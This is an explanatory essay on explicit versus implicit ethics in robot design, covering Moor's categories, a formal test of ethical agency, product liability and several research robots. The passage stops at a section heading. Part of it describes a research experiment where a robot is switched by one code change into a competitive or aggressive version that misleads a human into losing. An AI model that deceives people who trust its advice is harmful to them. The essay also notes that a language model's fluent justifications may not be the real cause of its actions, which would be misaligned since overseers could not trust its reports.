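# Explicit and Implicit Ethics in Robot Design, and How a Design's Ethical Commitments Can Be Identified

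## What it means for a robot's design to contain ethics

A robot's design contains ethics when it settles a conflict between things people value. Some designers write an ethical rule and program the robot to follow it. Far more often, nobody writes such a rule, but a number in the software or the height of a sensor still makes the robot favour one value over another. Writers on the subject call the first kind of ethics explicit and the second implicit. Implicit ethics is harder to study because outsiders have no written rule to read and must work out the robot's priorities from the machine itself.

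*From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (Landuyt, 2026), a mechanical engineering thesis at Delft, describes a robotic porter that moves medical goods or waste through hospital corridors where patients also walk. If a patient with a walking frame approaches in a narrow corridor, the robot can slow down to give her room and deliver late, or it can keep its speed and pass close to her, which may frighten her. It can also freeze. According to Landuyt, the standard open-source navigation software tends to stop or rotate when a person blocks the way, and often ends in deadlock. Even an engineer who never considered the patient has determined how the robot will treat her, because its behavior follows from its settings.

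### Planners, weights and thresholds

The planner is the software that chooses a robot's next movements. A common type generates many candidate paths, scores each with a formula called the cost function, and sends the robot along the path with the lowest score. The cost function is usually a weighted sum, in which each term measures something the engineers want more or less of and is multiplied by a number called a weight. Landuyt's planner generated 250 candidate paths every 0.05 seconds, each covering the next three seconds. Its cost function had three terms, for progress toward the goal, for obstacles, and for keeping to one side when passing a person (switching sides halfway raised the score).

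Two terms are enough to see how this settles the conflict in the corridor:

cost = (*w*₁ × seconds lost) + (*w*₂ × metres inside the patient's space)

Suppose the patient's space extends 1.2 metres around her. Slowing down delays the robot by 4 seconds but keeps it outside that space. Passing at full speed causes no delay but brings the robot within 0.5 metres of her, 0.7 metres inside her space. If each second of delay has a weight *w*₁ of 1 and each metre of intrusion has a weight *w*₂ of 5, the penalty is 4 for slowing down and 3.5 for passing close, so the robot passes close. If only *w*₂ changes, from 5 to 6, the penalty for passing close rises to 4.2 and the robot slows down.

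Only the ratio of the weights matters, because doubling both leaves every choice the same. The ratio is an exchange rate between the patient's space and delay. At 5 to 1, one metre of space is worth five seconds of delay. This is true even if the engineer arrived at 5 by trying values until the robot stopped getting stuck behind laundry carts.

Weights can only act on what the robot has detected, and detection depends on thresholds, the values at which the robot acts. Suppose the camera software estimates the probability that the shape ahead is a person, and the robot brakes when it reaches 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 makes the robot brake for more carts and shadows, which delays deliveries, while raising it makes the robot brake late, or never, for some people, which frightens patients. Some thresholds are distances. Landuyt gives half a metre as an example of the minimum clearance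 that engineers readily use to represent the value of safety, and points out that dignity and attentiveness have no such ready number. A value that nobody has found a way to measure can't be included in the planner's cost function.

### Ethical commitments

An ethical commitment of a design is a priority or limit that the design puts into effect when things people value conflict. Examples are the 5-to-1 exchange rate and a rule that the robot never comes within half a metre of anybody. A design can have a commitment that nobody believed in or even noticed. Commitments can also be bad, as when a porter robot always puts speed ahead of patients.

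In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, the philosopher Peter Asaro gives a reason to doubt that a robot's design can avoid containing ethics. He argues that a person in a dilemma can choose among ways of resolving it, or use none, but a robot's designers have to choose one and build it in. One of his examples is a hospital robot that dispenses medicines. If the robot serves patients in the order they arrive and a drug is running out in an epidemic, it gives the last doses to the people who reached the queue first, however badly those behind them need it. "First come, first served" is therefore an ethical policy, even though it looks like the absence of one. If the designers instead build in the hospital's established policy for shortages, Asaro says, they replicate the moral judgement in that policy and enforce it through the robot.

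Asaro also separates three meanings of "ethics in robotics": the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. A design's commitments belong to the first. Whether the engineer was careless in settling on 5 is a question about the second, and whether a visitor may kick the porter is a question about the third. Asaro wants all three treated together because he worries that people who regard robots as moral agents too early will use them to avoid responsibility. That worry is fair, but there is good reason to find out first what a design does, because people can't take responsibility for a priority that nobody has noticed.

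Ethical theories differ on which priorities are right, and four come up often in discussions of robots. In consequentialism, an action is judged by its results, so the porter should slow down if the fright and the risk outweigh the late delivery. In deontology, duties and prohibitions hold even where breaking them would bring better results, so the porter must not endanger a patient, however much time that would save. In virtue ethics, the standard is what a person of good character, such as someone considerate or brave, would do. Care ethics starts from the relationship between people who need care and people who give it. In Joan Tronto's version, on which Landuyt draws, care is a practice, and an act of care is incomplete until the caregiver has seen how the other person responded. By that standard, a porter that gets past safely but doesn't register the patient's flinch has not completed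 an act of care.

Cost functions can to some extent be matched to consequentialism, and fixed limits to deontology. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), the roboticist Alan Winfield reports that a philosopher judged Winfield's harm-minimising robot to implement consequentialist ethics in a limited sense. Winfield adds that a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, whereas it is much harder to see how to build one with an ethics of duty or virtue. But this match reveals little about what the designers thought. If an engineer gives closeness to patients a weight of a million, the porter robot will behave in nearly every corridor as if it had an absolute prohibition, though the engineer may have heard of neither theory.

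### Moor's four kinds of machine

The terms "implicit" and "explicit" come largely from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, who published a classification of machines in 2006. He restated it for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* in 2009.

An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's examples are a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time and the robot camel jockeys used in Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of children as jockeys.

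An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. Aircraft carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground or on a collision path with another plane. A cash machine has to give out the right amount of money, so it checks that the funds are available and often limits daily withdrawals. The makers of these machines designed them to avoid certain bad results, but the machines themselves contain no representation of ethics.

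An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles collide. For this kind Moor had to go to fiction, to Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. (The first forbids them to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing.)

A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgements in a wide range of situations, can often justify them, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Moor's example is a normal adult human.

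Moor also describes an "implicit unethical agent", the spam zombie, which is an ordinary computer that a virus has configured to send junk mail to large numbers of people. The word "ethical" has two meanings in Moor's terms, which Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) distinguish in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*. In "implicit ethical agent" it means *in accordance with ethics*, the opposite of "unethical", while in "explicit ethical agent" it means *concerned with ethics*, the opposite of "amoral". An explicit ethical agent therefore need not behave any better than an implicit one, since it might reason about ethics and reach terrible conclusions.

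Moor thought robot ethics should aim for explicit agents, and wrote that anyone who settled for implicit ones would be "content with too little". Few robots have met that goal. Winfield's 2015 essay classes most robots as ethical impact agents, and those that stop when a person steps in front of them as implicit ethical agents. Winfield still knew of no ethical robot in use outside research when writing *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025). *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* (Czyszczoń, 2025) still uses Moor's classification as a baseline and puts most current AI applications, including autonomous vehicles, in the implicit class.

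The porter that prioritizes speed fits this scheme awkwardly. Nobody built an ethical safeguard into it, so Moor would class it as only an ethical impact agent, like the watch. Yet it has a definite commitment, which it will act on in every corridor.

### Two questions behind the same two words

The awkwardness arises because "explicit" and "implicit" answer two different questions. One is about the designers: did they state the commitments as ethical, in the program or in its documents? If so, the design has explicit ethics. If the commitments follow from technical choices that nobody stated as ethical, the design has implicit ethics. The other question is about the machine: does it represent ethical considerations and use them to choose? Moor's labels answer that one. (Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the answer may sometimes be a matter of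 degree.)

The two questions can have different answers, so there are four possible combinations. Suppose a bank publishes a page explaining that it caps daily withdrawals to protect customers from thieves. The design's ethics is then explicit, but the cash machine is still an implicit ethical agent because it only compares two numbers.

Designers can state a robot's ethics and also have the robot represent them. Winfield's experimental robots predict the outcome of each possible action, score its danger from 0 to 10, and choose using a rule for avoiding harm that their builders wrote down as ethical. Winfield counts these robots as explicit ethical agents. However, *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) offers formal definitions under which a machine that merely maximises over numbers someone gave it is still an implicit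 ethical agent.

Designers can also state an ethical aim and build a machine that merely carries it out. For example, the makers of a robot vacuum cleaner might write in its documentation that it should spare insects for moral reasons. The robot itself only detects an insect and stops, as it would at the top of a staircase.

In other designs, the ethics is neither stated nor represented. Landuyt found a clear example in the planner code that the porter project had inherited. The published formula shows the weights as adjustable, but in the code they were fixed numbers inside the program's main loop, −11.0 for keeping to one side of a person and 2.0 for progress toward the goal, and changing them meant editing the source. Landuyt reads this as politeness counting 5.5 times as much as efficiency. The ratio of weights is a ratio of importance only if the terms themselves are similar in size,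 since a term with tiny values can have a huge weight and hardly affect anything. The weights still set a priority between courtesy and speed, even if its exact size is unclear, and they were arbitrary constants that no one had presented as an ethical choice.

The remaining combination is a machine that represents ethical considerations its designers never stated. Suppose a firm connects a large language model to a porter and instructs it only to deliver supplies. Faced with the patient in the corridor, the model might generate a passage weighing her fear against another patient's need for the medicine, and pick a path accordingly. The passage would probably sound sensible. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) put ethical questions to models from eight companies and found broadly similar judgements that emphasised minimising harm, fairness and context. But those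 answers were text, and a fluent justification doesn't establish that the considerations in it produced the porter's movement. Some of the ethics may also have been stated after all. If the company that trained the model gave it written principles, people who had never seen the porter stated part of its ethics.

An inspector who looked for ethics only in documents would find it in the harm-predicting robot and the vacuum cleaner. An inspector who looked only for ethical concepts used inside the machine would find them in the harm-predicting robot and perhaps in the porter with the language model. Neither inspector would find any ethics in the porter with the two unexplained numbers.

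## Where the line between implicit and explicit ethical agents is drawn

Moor's test requires an inspector to look inside a machine and decide whether anything there represents ethical considerations. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues doubted that inspectors could do this reliably. In 2018 they proposed instead to distinguish implicit from explicit ethical agents by comparing how a machine behaves with how people expect it to behave. They gave formal definitions and a proof, so anyone can check the proposal, and parts of it fail.

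### Two objections to Moor

One of their objections is that the internal logic of advanced software is very hard to follow. They read Moor as holding that only this logic can show whether a machine is an implicit or an explicit ethical agent. A regulator would then have to understand the logic before classifying the machine, and might never manage to. If nothing else can show the difference, they write, Moor's scheme is a "non-starter" for regulation.

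They also object that Moor never explained what "ethical" means. If it means "following an ethical theory", such as utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism in which the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, then good results are not enough. Nobody would call a calculator a utilitarian for maximising the large benefits of correct arithmetic, but a person who always gets the sums wrong could be one, because she is trying to apply the principle. To avoid having to decide when a machine has adopted a theory, they use "ethical" for whatever meets a concrete set of expectations, which somebody has to supply before the test can begin.

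The opacity objection is unfair to Moor, who had already suggested a way of judging robots from the outside. In 2007 he recommended the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a machine's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. An explicit ethical agent would then only need to act as if it had general principles. Moor thought the most convincing evidence would be a robot's justifications for its decisions. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues rightly reject that evidence, because a machine, like the porter's language model, could give reasons for nearly everything it did, whatever the actual cause.

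### The observer's test

Their own test applies to a machine at a given moment, when it has a given set of options. Two conditions have to hold for the machine to count as an explicit ethical agent:

- Condition I: observers have identified which options are "ethical" according to a theory that partly predicts the machine's behaviour, and predicts it better than any other known theory.
- Condition II: nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those ethical options.

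A learning algorithm fails condition I if its choices fit no theory of ethical action, and a machine fails condition II if it fits a theory so well that its maker can offer the theory as a guarantee.

The authors require an ethical machine to be unpredictable. They argue that the most important norms are vague and depend on context, so only someone who can reason about how to apply them can make much use of them. For example, people may want a self-driving car to break a traffic rule when that would greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident. Nobody can list all such cases in advance, so the car has to work them out, and anyone who relies on its reasoning has no guarantee of how it will behave. The authors don't define autonomy formally, and treat people's inability to predict or control a machine as evidence of it.

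Condition II still has an awkward result, because it implies that a robot stops being an explicit ethical agent once it becomes reliable enough. If a nurse's colleagues are certain that she would never push a toddler down the stairs, they don't conclude that she is incapable of ethical reasoning. A defender of the condition could answer that the nurse is at least able to push the child, whereas an implicit agent is unable to violate the expectation. But condition II tests only whether other people are certain of what the agent will do, not whether the agent is able to do otherwise.

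### The definitions and the proof

The formal version starts from the set *A* of actions open to the machine at that moment. Three subsets matter:

- *M*, the actions that the machine permits;
- *E*, the actions that people's expectations permit;
- *D*, the defects, meaning actions that would show that the machine doesn't work as its manufacturer promised.

In the paper these are *G*α, *G*β and *C*. The paper also defines two kinds of ethical equivalence. *x* ≈ₘ *y* means that the machine treats actions *x* and *y* as ethically equal, and *x* ≈ₑ *y* means that they are equal according to people's expectations. The paper assumes that any action as good as a permitted one is also permitted, so *E* contains everything equivalent to its members under ≈ₑ. It also assumes that no permitted action is a defect, so *D* and *E* share no members.

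**Definition 1.** A machine is *implicitly* ethical at *A* if

(a) *x* ≈ₑ *y* for all *x* and *y* in *M*;
(b) *A* ∖ *M* = *D*;
(c) *M* ⊆ *E*.

*A* ∖ *M* is the set of actions in *A* that are not in *M*. In words, all the actions the machine permits are equally good by people's standards, any action it doesn't permit would be a defect, and it permits nothing that people forbid.

**Definition 2.** A machine is *explicitly* ethical at *A* if

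(a) whenever *x* is in *M* and *x* ≈ₑ *y*, *y* is in *M* too;
(b) whenever *x* is in *E* and *x* ≈ₘ *y*, *y* is in *E* too;
(c) (*A* ∖ *E*) ∖ *D* ≠ ∅.

Clause (a) means that if the machine permits an action, it also permits every action that people consider equally good. Clause (b) means that it never treats a permitted action and a forbidden one as equal. Clause (c) means that the machine could take at least one forbidden action without being defective. The clauses don't require the machine to permit only what people permit. This is intentional, because an explicit agent is meant to be capable of behaving badly.

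Under Definition 1, the implicit agent permits exactly the actions that people permit, although the paper describes it as permitting a "subset" of them, which suggests that it could permit fewer. No member of *E* is a defect, so all of *E* lies outside *D*. By clause (b), the actions outside *D* are exactly the members of *M*, so *E* ⊆ *M*. Clause (c) gives *M* ⊆ *E*, so the two sets are equal.

The main result, that no machine can be both implicit and explicit at the same *A*, follows directly from the definitions. If a machine meets Definition 1, then *M* = *E*, so the forbidden actions *A* ∖ *E* are the same as *A* ∖ *M*, which is *D*. Every forbidden action is therefore a defect, and clause (c) of Definition 2 fails. The proof does not use clauses (a) and (b), which concern ethical discernment, so the list of defects separates the two kinds of agent.

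### The floor cleaner and the toddler

The proposal's example is a robotic floor cleaner that might push a toddler down some stairs. Suppose its only options are to clean around the child, stop, or push. People find the first two equally acceptable and forbid the third, so *E* = {around, stop}. Suppose also that the cleaner's software draws the same distinctions, so that *M* = *E* and ≈ₘ agrees with ≈ₑ.

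If the manufacturer promises that the cleaner will never push a child, then *D* = {push}. The cleaner meets Definition 1, since the actions it permits are equally good, the only action it rules out is a defect, and it permits nothing forbidden. It isn't explicit, because every forbidden action is also a defect.

Now suppose the company deletes the promise from the manual. *D* is then empty, so pushing is still forbidden but is no longer a defect. Clause (b) of Definition 1 fails because the machine still rules out pushing. All three clauses of Definition 2 hold, so the cleaner is now an explicit ethical agent, even though its software and the house are unchanged.

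This also contradicts what the authors write about the example. They imagine a manufacturer who can't guarantee that the cleaner will never push a toddler, and they see no ethical problem as long as the cleaner is "clearly marked as implicitly ethical" and supervised. Under Definition 1 that label would be false, because with no defects, clause (b) requires *M* to include every action, including pushing a toddler, and clause (c) then fails.

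An over-cautious cleaning robot also fits neither definition. Suppose it always stops near a child and treats cleaning around her as off limits, while the manufacturer promises only that it won't push her. It isn't implicit, because it rules out cleaning around her, which is not a defect. It isn't explicit either, because it permits stopping but not cleaning around her, which is equally good. Yet a safety engineer might well build such a machine, and Moor would readily call it an implicit ethical agent.

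The definitions work least well for a machine that has no ethical categories, or none that anyone can discern. In such cases, the authors by default treat *M* as empty and ≈ₘ as the same as ≈ₑ. Clause (a) of Definition 2 then holds trivially, since *M* has no members to check. Clause (b) holds because *E* already contains everything equivalent to its members under ≈ₑ. Only clause (c) is left to test, so the machine counts as explicitly ethical whenever some forbidden action is not a defect. A cleaner that picks among its three options at random and is sold without any promise would qualify, although under condition I it plainly should not.

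The fault is in the default, which credits the machine with people's own distinctions when nobody can find any in it. Requiring *M* to have at least one member would not be enough, because the random cleaner could be described as permitting all three actions, and it would still pass using people's distinctions. A better default is that a machine with no discernible categories treats all actions as equal. Then around ≈ₘ push, and clause (b) fails, as it should, because one is permitted and the other forbidden. More generally, *M* and ≈ₘ should come from the predictive theory that condition I requires, which the formal definitions leave out.

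The problem with the promise needs a different fix. Condition II is about what people are *unable* to guarantee, whereas *D* depends on what a manufacturer has chosen to guarantee. *D* could instead contain every action that the evidence would allow somebody to rule out, whether or not the manufacturer has promised anything. Deleting a sentence from the manual would then not change how the agent is classified. But a new method of checking software could still turn an explicit agent into an implicit one without any change to the machine. That may be unavoidable in a test designed for observers, but it means the labels partly describe what the observers know.

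### The same robots under different labels

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues don't always follow their own definitions. They classify a machine that only maximises over a given table of utilities as implicit. But the cleaner without a promise could be using such a table, with 10 for cleaning around the child, 10 for stopping and −1,000 for pushing, and Definition 2 makes it explicit. They call the table-driven machine implicit because it doesn't reason autonomously about its numbers. An observer would have to look inside the machine to know that, which is what they criticised Moor for requiring.

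Other writers classify similar machines as explicit agents. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives "using formal methods to estimate utility" as its example of what Moor's explicit agents do. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan imagine a car that, facing an unavoidable crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves toward the smaller number, because this maximises happiness and maximising happiness is right. They classify the car as explicit. But its program need only compare two counts, and the same program could have been written to reduce insurance claims. The moral reason may exist only in the designers' minds, so the example conflates what the designers intended with what the machine represents. Formosa and Ryan concede that the dividing line may be unclear in marginal cases.

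The roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a module that can veto a military robot's use of lethal force, has been classified as both implicit and explicit. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues cite an unmanned vehicle with this governor as an example of an implicit agent, along with ETHAN, a system that ranks plans by the ethical principles they would violate. But *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (Dennis and Slavkovik, 2018), published the same year, included both in a survey of explicitly ethical systems, as well as Winfield's harm-predicting robots. Marija Slavkovik co-wrote both papers. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) also treats Arkin's and Winfield's systems as explicit. Its survey of 48 machines included only those that are "explicitly sensitive to ethical variables" in Moor's sense.

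ETHAN illustrates the disagreement. Dennis and Slavkovik report that researchers checked it with software that goes through every possible run of a model, and fed it plans with every combination of ethical violations. The check showed that ETHAN selects a plan only if every alternative would violate something more serious. Someone who accepts condition II could call ETHAN implicit because this proof guarantees something about its choices. But the proof assumes that the plans arrive with correct ethical labels, and does not show whether the robot will recognise a toddler. It guarantees that the machine will take certain considerations into account, and Dyrkolbotn and colleagues say elsewhere in their paper that this is how to verify an *explicit* agent. Dennis and Slavkovik want machines that reason about right and wrong and provably do no wrong, a combination that condition II excludes by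 definition.

Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Ethics*, describe the five experimental ethical robots they know of as "certainly implicit and, arguably, explicit". Under the 2018 proof, nothing could be both in the same situation, but Winfield and his co-authors use the terms in Moor's sense, in which a robot designed to avoid unethical outcomes can also reason about ethics. Moor expressly allowed one machine to be more than one kind of agent. Even so, they use the labels inconsistently in the 2019 article, calling a robot that refuses orders which would harm it "more properly" implicit, then counting it among the five that are arguably explicit.

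Some later writers have moved the line again. Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2021), in *Immune Moral Models?*, cite the 2018 paper but sort machines by how engineers make them. They call machines built around a chosen ethical theory or code implicit "by definition", and those that learn what is ethical from experience explicit. Winfield's robots, with their hard-coded rules, would therefore be implicit, and a neural network trained on examples would be explicit even if nobody could tell what it had learned. The 2018 proposal might not count such a network as explicit, since it may fail condition I. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) returns to what happens inside the machine, and calls a system explicitly ethical if it considers questions of right and wrong while deciding. Readers therefore learn very little from the description "explicitly ethical" unless the writer says which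 test the robot passed.

### Wallach and Allen's scale

In their 2008 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen proposed a scale with two dimensions, autonomy and sensitivity, instead of a dividing line. Autonomy is what a machine has the power to do without supervision, and sensitivity is the range of relevant information it can respond to. Yale Scientific reports Wallach's examples of a hammer, which has neither, and a thermostat, which is sensitive to temperature and has the autonomy to turn on a furnace.

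A machine has *operational morality* when its designers have foreseen the situations it will meet and programmed an appropriate response to each, which is possible for simple systems in limited settings. *From Asimov’s laws to real world challenges* describes how this approach fails as machines gain autonomy and sensitivity, because the possible courses of action become too many for any designer to settle in advance. Such machines need *functional morality*, the capacity to assess a moral challenge and respond to it themselves, which still falls short of full moral agency.

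Dennis and Slavkovik equate operational morality with implicit agents and functional morality with explicit ones. This is convenient, but it combines two separate dimensions, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. The hospital porter with the unexamined weights has a fair amount of autonomy, since it chooses its own path through a crowded corridor, but almost no sensitivity to how its choices affect patients. It hardly has operational morality either, because its designers never worked out how it should treat patients. Wallach and Allen's view that autonomy and sensitivity should develop together explains what is wrong with the porter better than either of Moor's labels.

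In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, again including Slavkovik, also concluded that a machine's capacity for moral agency was "more of a sliding scale" than a yes-or-no matter. The 2018 proof is partly compatible with this because it concerns one choice at a time. A robot could be an implicit ethical agent in a corridor where its maker can guarantee its behaviour and an explicit one in a street where nobody can. Czyszczoń has since proposed giving systems scores for complexity, autonomy and predictability, which would make the certainty in condition II a matter of degree.

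### Who answers for the harm

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues are interested in the line largely because of product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. A toaster that electrocutes the person who presses its button has malfunctioned rather than committed a crime, even if it also gives clever dietary advice. They argue that the same holds for every implicit ethical agent, because its failure to meet an expectation is evidence of a defect.

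The paper argues that when an explicit agent does something wrong, nobody can infer a defect from that alone, because the machine may have chosen badly even though its developers did their best. Courts would then need something like a standard of due care for the machine's own conduct, perhaps even a concept of negligence for machines. The paper considers two ways of avoiding this. Regulators could require all machines to be implicit agents, but they would have to restrict machine learning drastically. Or the law could make companies pay even without a proven causal link, but the paper warns that this would discourage work on explicit agents and leave little reason to investigate what went wrong.

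The floor cleaner example shows a serious problem with this argument. If withdrawing a promise makes a machine explicit, and ordinary product liability is inadequate for explicit machines, then a manufacturer can weaken its own liability by promising less, which is surely unintended. *Specifying Agent Ethics* avoids the problem by keeping people responsible. It holds that explicitly ethical systems are not full moral agents, so the developer or deployer has to ensure that the systems' reasoning is ethical. Moor also took a more practical view, that robots of this kind could be causally responsible for harm and that people could repair them.

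The European Union has extended product liability to software instead of creating a standard of care for machines. Czyszczoń describes the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive keeps liability without fault, widens the concept of a defect, and lets courts presume causation where the technology is complex. A companion proposal on fault-based liability for AI stalled, and in February 2025 the European Commission listed it for possible withdrawal. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, so a company can't narrow what counts as a defect by changing the manual. A cleaning robot that pushes a toddler down the stairs would almost certainly be defective whatever its maker had promised. The set of defects, *D*, would then contain every forbidden action that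 falls short of the expected safety. Where people's expectations concern only safety, no machine could satisfy clause (c) of Definition 2, so none would count as an explicit ethical agent under European product law.

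## How stated ethical rules work inside a robot

Whichever label a robot gets, its designers may have written ethical rules for it, which software then has to turn into movements. Designers have mostly done this in four ways: decision trees, filters that veto actions, simulations that score the results of actions and, more recently, plain-English constitutions for robots run by language models. All four leave much of the robot's ethics unstated.

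### A decision tree with reasons attached

Robot vacuum cleaners normally suck up beetles. In *LADYBIRD*, Bendel (2017) designed one that would spare ladybirds and other harmless small animals. Its colour sensors check for the red or yellow of a ladybird's back, pattern recognition checks for dots, and image recognition tries to identify the whole animal. Bendel recommends combining these methods because a piece of pizza can also be red with dots.

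The software then checks whether anything is in the way, whether it is an animal and how big it is. A cat poses no problem because it won't fit into the nozzle, but a ladybird will, so the robot stops and, if necessary, alerts its owner. Each branch of this decision tree can carry numbered notes giving the designers' reasons, which may be moral, economic or about safe operation. The notes don't affect the robot, but they help programmers justify each branch, and a manufacturer could print them in the manual.

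The design makes an exception for spiders, woodlice and flies, because some people buy a vacuum cleaner to get rid of them. Bendel admits that this contradicts the animal-friendly approach, but argues that a household robot needs no universal ethics. He says it does what its owner would do, and buyers who disagree can choose another model or have theirs modified. But if killing a harmless animal is wrong, it's hard to see why owning the vacuum cleaner makes it acceptable.

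A tree like this fails when the right action depends on something that no branch checks. LADYBIRD's tree checks what kind of animal is in the way but not how many there are, an omission that Bendel acknowledges. The robot would therefore stop for each beetle in an infestation, just as it would for a single stray one.

### A filter on proposed actions

The ethical governor, which Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech described in 2009, takes over only once other software in a military robot has proposed an attack. Its inputs are the proposal, whatever the robot's sensors and databases report about the target and its surroundings, and a list of constraints from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation, and the test combines them:

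permit the attack = (no prohibition applies) AND (at least one obligation applies)

The governor therefore vetoes any attack that no rule calls for, even if the attack breaks no rule. If an attack passes, the governor searches for a weapon and a firing position that would achieve the aim with acceptable harm to civilians, and it blocks the attack if it finds none. In one simulated scenario, the governor blocked an attack on enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery because cemeteries were protected.

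The governor can apply the cemetery rule only if other software or a person has identified the place as a cemetery. It relies on them to distinguish fighters from civilians too, which is often the hardest part of the decision. Somebody also has to set how much harm is "acceptable" for each level of military need, so the rules include a judgment about how many civilian lives a military aim is worth.

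A governor that only filters proposed actions can't suggest a better one. If the robot should warn nearby villagers but its planning software never proposes doing so, the governor can't approve it. The governor's default is to do nothing, which makes sense for a weapon. In a robot that dispenses medicines, the same default would treat withholding a drug as safe.

### Simulating and scoring consequences

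A robot that is meant to prevent harm, and not merely to avoid causing it, has to predict what will happen to other people. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built a "consequence engine" that does so by simulation. They start with a robot and a human who are both heading for a hole in the ground. On the engine's scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), the robot's four options score as follows:

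| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot then uses a short rule to choose its action. If every action is equally safe for the human, it takes one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here it goes ahead right and bumps into her, which scores a 4 and keeps her out of the hole.

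The rule always puts the human's safety before the robot's, however small the benefit to the human. Suppose one action would destroy the robot and leave the human with a danger of 1, while another would leave the robot unharmed and the human with a danger of 2. A robot following the rule would choose the first action. That may be right for a cheap machine, but less so for one carrying blood to an operating theatre, because the table has no column for danger to the patient there.

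The team tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with an imaginary hole. One e-puck had the engine. Another stood in for the human and drove straight at the hole, which it couldn't detect. Every half second, a laptop simulated the next 10 seconds for each of about 30 actions the first robot could take. Each action was driving to a different point on a grid. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could fit the 300 seconds of simulation this required into each half second.

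On its own, the robot avoided the hole every time. With one proxy human, played by another robot, it also succeeded in every run by heading that robot off, though the paper doesn't report the number of runs. The researchers then added a second proxy human at the same distance from the hole as the first and did 33 runs. The robot saved one proxy in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14.

In a blog post of the same title, Winfield (2014) explains that there was clearly time to save one proxy. The robot failed because it would start toward one, detect the danger to the other, turn, and arrive too late for both. The team had decided not to program a rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write it and partly because they wanted a balanced dilemma.

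Even without the rule, the robot had a policy, which was to reconsider everything twice a second. In 42% of the runs, this policy failed to rescue either proxy. In the rest, small differences in starting position and timing determined which proxies it rescued. Picking one proxy at random and sticking with it would probably have worked better. A reader pointed out under Winfield's post that Asimov's later robots did this when two options were equally bad.

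The proxies were also easy to divert. They moved in a straight line and always turned away when the rescuer came close, whereas a startled person might step backwards into the hole. Winfield (2025) later explained that the "collision" worth 4 points was ordinary obstacle avoidance, with no contact.

### The shell game

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) developed the idea into the Ethical Layer, a separate piece of software that supplements a robot's normal controller. It generates possible actions, predicts their outcomes, scores them, and can enforce or block an action. They used it on Naos, humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the e-puck system evaluated every action on its grid, while the Nao system sampled only some of the available options. The Nao system could therefore miss the best action.

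*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) uses the layer in a version of the shell game, the street swindle in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One Nao stands in for the human player, who must walk to one of two buttons without knowing which is correct. The other Nao, her assistant, knows the correct button. About once a second, the assistant works out from her direction which button she is heading for and considers five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. The software assumes that she will go wherever the assistant points.

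Each predicted outcome gets a desirability score, once for the human and once for the assistant:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Here *d* is the final distance in metres from the wrong button. Someone standing on the wrong button scores 0.08, and someone half a metre away scores 0.92. Beyond that the score is close to 1. The layer enforces the action with the highest total score, provided that the best and worst actions differ by more than 0.2. The experimenters changed only the line of code that turns the two scores into a total:

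| Version | Total score | If the human heads for the correct button | If she heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | *q* of the human | Assistant does nothing, and she wins | Assistant points to the correct one, and she switches |
| Competitive | *q* of the assistant | Assistant goes there itself and blocks her | Assistant goes to the correct one, and she loses |
| Aggressive | −*q* of the human | Assistant points to the wrong one, and she switches | Assistant does nothing, and she loses |

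Vanderelst and Winfield show three repetitions of each case, and the robots behaved as the table describes. They call the result "hardly surprising", since helping a person and harming her require the same predictions about her. The aggressive version depends on her trust, though, and a real player who had lost once by following the assistant's advice would probably ignore it the next time.

Even the helpful version relies on choices that aren't in the formula. When the human is already heading for the correct button, doing nothing and pointing to that button should score the same, because she ends up in the same place. The assistant did nothing, so some default outside the formula must have decided between them. The formula also takes only one person into account. That seems fair when the other person is a swindler, but if the stallholder is honest, a robot with X-ray vision that tells its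 owner where the ball is would get the same score for helping her cheat.

### Written constitutions

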